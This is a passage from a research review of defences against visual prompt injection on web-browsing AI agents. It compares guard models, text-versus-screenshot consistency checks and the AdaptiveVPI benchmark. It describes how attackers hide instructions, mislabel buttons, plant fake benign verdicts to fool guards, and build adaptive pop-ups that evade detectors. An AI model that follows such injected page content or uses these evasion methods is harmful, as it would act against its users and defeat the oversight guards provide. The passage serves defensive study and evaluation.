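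On images from WAInjectBench, SnapGuard detected an average of 66% of attacks, and GPT-4o detected 55%. But SnapGuard wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged almost none. A low edge score is weak evidence that a page is malicious, because a plain sign-in page or a large cookie notice will also lower the score.

### A guard that reads both

The detector *WARD* receives the user's task, the page's HTML and a screenshot, so it can look for an attack that appears in only the HTML or only the screenshot. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small versions of it, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, that run alongside the agent so the agent doesn't have to wait.

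Their main training set has 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 imitation platforms, such as email and messaging services. They inserted malicious text into the HTML, the screenshot or both. They also inserted harmless text through the same channels, so the guard couldn't learn to flag any added banner or message.

The next stage of training dealt with attacks on the guard itself. An attacker who knows the format of the guard's answers can put a fake answer on the page that declares the page benign. Before this training, such text cut the 2-billion-parameter version's detection rate to 17.3% on one benchmark. Afterwards, both versions detected every attack in these tests. In the last stage, another model repeatedly rewrote attacks until some got past the guard, and the guard then trained on those.

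Both versions detected every attack in four benchmarks not used in training, including WASP and VPI-Bench. Against an attacker with up to ten attempts per case, the guard failed in at most 5.6% of cases. On WebArena with a GPT-4o agent, it flagged about 0.25% of 7,605 harmless steps and lowered task success by less than half a percentage point.

### How false alarms add up

A low false alarm rate per check can still interrupt many tasks. At a false alarm rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Liu and colleagues applied this to pages of comments, which contained 6.7 pieces of text on average. When they counted an alarm from any of the five text detectors, the false alarm rate was 2.5% per piece and an estimated 15.5% per page. Over a ten-step task, SnapGuard's 14% rate on screenshots would give a 78% chance of at least one false alarm, and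 WARD's 0.25% rate would give a 2.5% chance. The real chances are probably lower, because consecutive screenshots of one page tend to produce the same result.

Attacks are also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages in every million. At WARD's false-alarm rate, a million harmless pages would produce around 2,500 false alarms, so more than 99% of alarms would be false even if the guard caught every attack. An agent that works mostly in inboxes and comment threads will probably encounter attacks more often than this survey of public pages suggests. But if most warnings are false, users will learn to dismiss them, and an automatic stop will mostly interrupt legitimate work.

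### Comparing the page text with the pixels

A consistency check looks for disagreement between the page's text and its screenshot, without having to decide whether any of the words are malicious. It could work as follows:

1. The software captures the page text and the screenshot at the same moment, and gets each element's position from the browser.
2. A text-recognition program reads the screenshot and records where each word appears.
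3. The software matches each element to the words inside its area of the screenshot.
4. It flags text that appears in only one of the two sources, and labels that disagree.

If T(n) is the set of words the page text gives for element n, and V(n) is the set of words recognised in its area, then T(n) \ V(n) contains the words missing from the screen, and V(n) \ T(n) contains the words missing from the page text. On the lamp page, the comparison would give:

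| Element | Words in the page text | Words in the screenshot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | "Mine started to flicker after a week." | The same | Match |
| Hidden paragraph | The full paragraph | None | Flag |
| Button | "Confirm order" | "Cancel" | Flag |
| Photo | "Black desk lamp" | None | Flag, unless the software exempts alternative text |

The hidden paragraph has no position because `display:none` removes it from the layout. The software can flag the paragraph if it takes the text from the DOM. An accessibility tree normally omits the paragraph but still contains text hidden in other ways, such as the instruction in Deivasigamani and colleagues' phone test that appeared only in the tree.

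When a button's visible label differs from its accessible name, the software could pass both to the model or refuse to click until the user has looked at the page. The check should allow some differences, since "Cancel order" is a reasonable accessible name for a button that shows "Cancel". The accessibility guidelines require the name to contain the visible text, and applying that rule would accept "Cancel order" but still catch "Confirm order".

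The stranger's review passes the cross-check because it is the same in the page text and the screenshot, and it would still pass if the reviewer added an instruction to the agent. A button that reads "Cancel" in both would also pass, even if clicking it places the order.

Legitimate pages will often fail the check because of icon buttons, screen-reader text and words inside a photo or canvas. Errors in the tree can also cause failures. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found that the tree can contain a placeholder for a dialog without the dialog itself, and that on Amazon a product grid appeared beneath a legal disclaimer in the tree. Matching by position avoids the problem of the misplaced grid, but the visible words in a missing dialog still have nothing to match. A developer can reduce false alarms by exempting alternative text and icon labels, but a dishonest site owner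 can then put an instruction in the exempted text.

### Tests of the comparison

The closest direct test is on documents. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that finds hidden instructions in PDF and HTML files. The tool first searches each block of text for phrases similar to known injections. For each suspicious block, it crops the matching area from an image of the page, runs text recognition on the crop and reports any suspicious words missing from the recognized text.

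PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 files that Murray made to cover different hiding techniques, and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions. It raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. On 3,257 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference, it raised three false alarms (0.09%).

That rate may not hold for web pages. The conference papers were all PDFs, and only two of the six documents with visible instructions were HTML. The low rate also depends on the phrase search, because PhantomLint never compares text that doesn't resemble an injection. It would miss the lamp page's button, whose accessible name is an ordinary phrase stored in an attribute rather than a block of text.

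Text recognition can also pick up text that a person would miss. Murray's software could read almost-white text on a white background, so the words appeared in both sources and would have passed the comparison. Murray therefore blurred low-contrast areas before reading them. PhantomLint took an average of 44 seconds per document on the real examples and 68 seconds on the conference papers, which is too slow to run at every step of a browser task.

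A check can be faster if the software works out what a person would see without reading an image. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes one for Office documents, Prism, which takes about half a millisecond per document. The researchers found 31 ways in which a text extractor's output can differ from the displayed document. Their five attacks misled all eight assistants they tested and contained no instructions, so a detector that searches for commands would have missed them. A browser already calculates each element's position and style, but it would still need to read the pixels to find words inside pictures.

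*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related check on a computer-use agent. One model writes a complete plan before seeing any page, and a vision model then finds the elements the plan refers to. The attacker put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, so when the plan called for closing a cookie pop-up, the vision model returned the advert's position. A checking model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared the vision model's answer with the DOM.

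The check stopped the attack on Google's static picture adverts because the DOM contained a frame labelled "Advertisement". It failed on adverts built from HTML, where a cookie frame replaced the advertisement frame. In those adverts, the attacker controlled both the picture and the text, so could make them agree. A check that covered more kinds of attack also stopped more harmless tasks.

No published study appears to have tested a full two-way comparison of page text and screenshot inside a working browser agent. Existing tests suggest it would be most useful against text that an attacker hides from people, and on sites where the attacker can alter only part of the markup.

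### Pop-ups that look ordinary

An attacker who knows about these checks can avoid hidden text and suspicious wording. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, tests this with a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI. Its pop-ups prompt the visitor to prove they are human, sign in again, allow notifications or add a browser extension, as real sites do. The only sign of the attack is the button's destination, which the screenshot doesn't show.

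The researchers combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three destinations: a file download, a fake sign-in page and a page requesting a permission. This gave 180 pages for screenshot-only agents and 180 for hybrid agents, and they ran each page three times. They counted an agent as compromised if, before any alarm, it requested the file, typed anything into the sign-in page or granted the permission. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

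For the adaptive attack, another copy of Qwen3-VL-8B received a description of the defence and tried up to ten versions of each pop-up, with feedback after each attempt. It could change the wording and the background, but not the destination. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent was compromised:

| Defence | Screenshot-only, original | Screenshot-only, adapted | Hybrid, original | Hybrid, adapted |
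|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Average of all defences | – | 91.87% | – | 91.99% |

The averages cover ten defences for screenshot-only agents and eleven for hybrid agents. WARD reduced compromise to zero on VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which openly state the harmful request, but it hardly reacted to the attacks tested here. SnapGuard did much better on the original pages, mainly because plain borders and backgrounds lowered its edge score. Most of that protection disappeared against the adaptive attacker, which could change the background.

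DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, so it often blocked clicks on the notification and extension pop-ups. It also raised false alarms on harmless pages, half of which had an ordinary cookie banner, in 43 of 60 hybrid runs and 5 of 60 screenshot-only runs.

The adaptive averages are close to the rates without a defence, partly because the search made the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent as well as better at evading detectors. For example, one text classifier never raised an alarm on the original pages, yet compromise under it still rose from 89.3% to 94.3%.

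### Retraining on the attacks

When the researchers retrained the larger version of the WARD detector on their new pop-up attack pages, compromise fell to zero for both agents. They then tested it on harmless versions of the pages, with a legitimate notice in the pop-up and no malicious destination. False alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the screenshot-only pages and to 76.7% on the hybrid ones. On harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, they rose from zero to 45.6% and 42.1%.

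The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers compared it with the results for the original pop-ups, not the adapted ones, and they describe no separate set of attack pages for testing. The detector may have learned to recognise this benchmark's pop-ups, and newly adapted ones might get past it.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a similar weakness in another kind of detector, a simple classifier that reads a vision model's internal activations. When they added malicious banners to screenshots, the classifier scored a random attacked step above a random clean one 99.8% of the time. But when they replaced the banner's words with gibberish, it couldn't reliably distinguish the two banners. It may have learned to detect banners rather than malicious instructions. The comparison used only 20 pairs and one model, so a moderate difference could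 have gone unnoticed. Even so, a detector's test set should include harmless pages that look as much like the attacks as possible.

### Giving the agent or guard the destination

AdaptiveVPI's test setup may have raised its compromise rates. The main tests used a single small model. Pages that had already fooled that model also compromised two other open models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, in 84% to 95% of runs on average, but the study tested no leading commercial model. Each pop-up had a single button and appeared over only a picture of a website, so the agent had little else to click.

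The hybrid agent also received less text than many real ones would. Its element list gave each element's index, role and label, but no link addresses, and the pop-up's message appeared only in the screenshot. A consistency check could have flagged the message because it was missing from the page text. A real attacker would probably build the pop-up in HTML, which would put the message in both the page text and the screenshot.

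With the link address, the agent or guard could tell an ordinary sign-in pop-up from an identical-looking one that leads to an attacker's site. Software can often read this address. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* describes a system that gets link addresses through the accessibility interface and attaches them to the matching elements. A "Continue" button that downloads a program from an unknown host should be easy to flag, and a third of the AdaptiveVPI pages used a direct download.

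The sign-in pages would be harder. Many legitimate sites send visitors to another company's address to log in, so a rule against leaving the site would cause new false alarms. An attacker could also register a believable address, or get past a check on the link by going through harmless intermediate sites, as in attacks that Foerster and colleagues describe. A small model might click the button even when shown the address.

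No published experiment appears to have measured how much the address would help. Researchers could show the same pop-ups with and without addresses, first to the agent and then to the guard. The experiment would need harmless pop-ups that lead to real sign-in services, to measure false alarms, and an adaptive attacker who can choose both the address and the wording.
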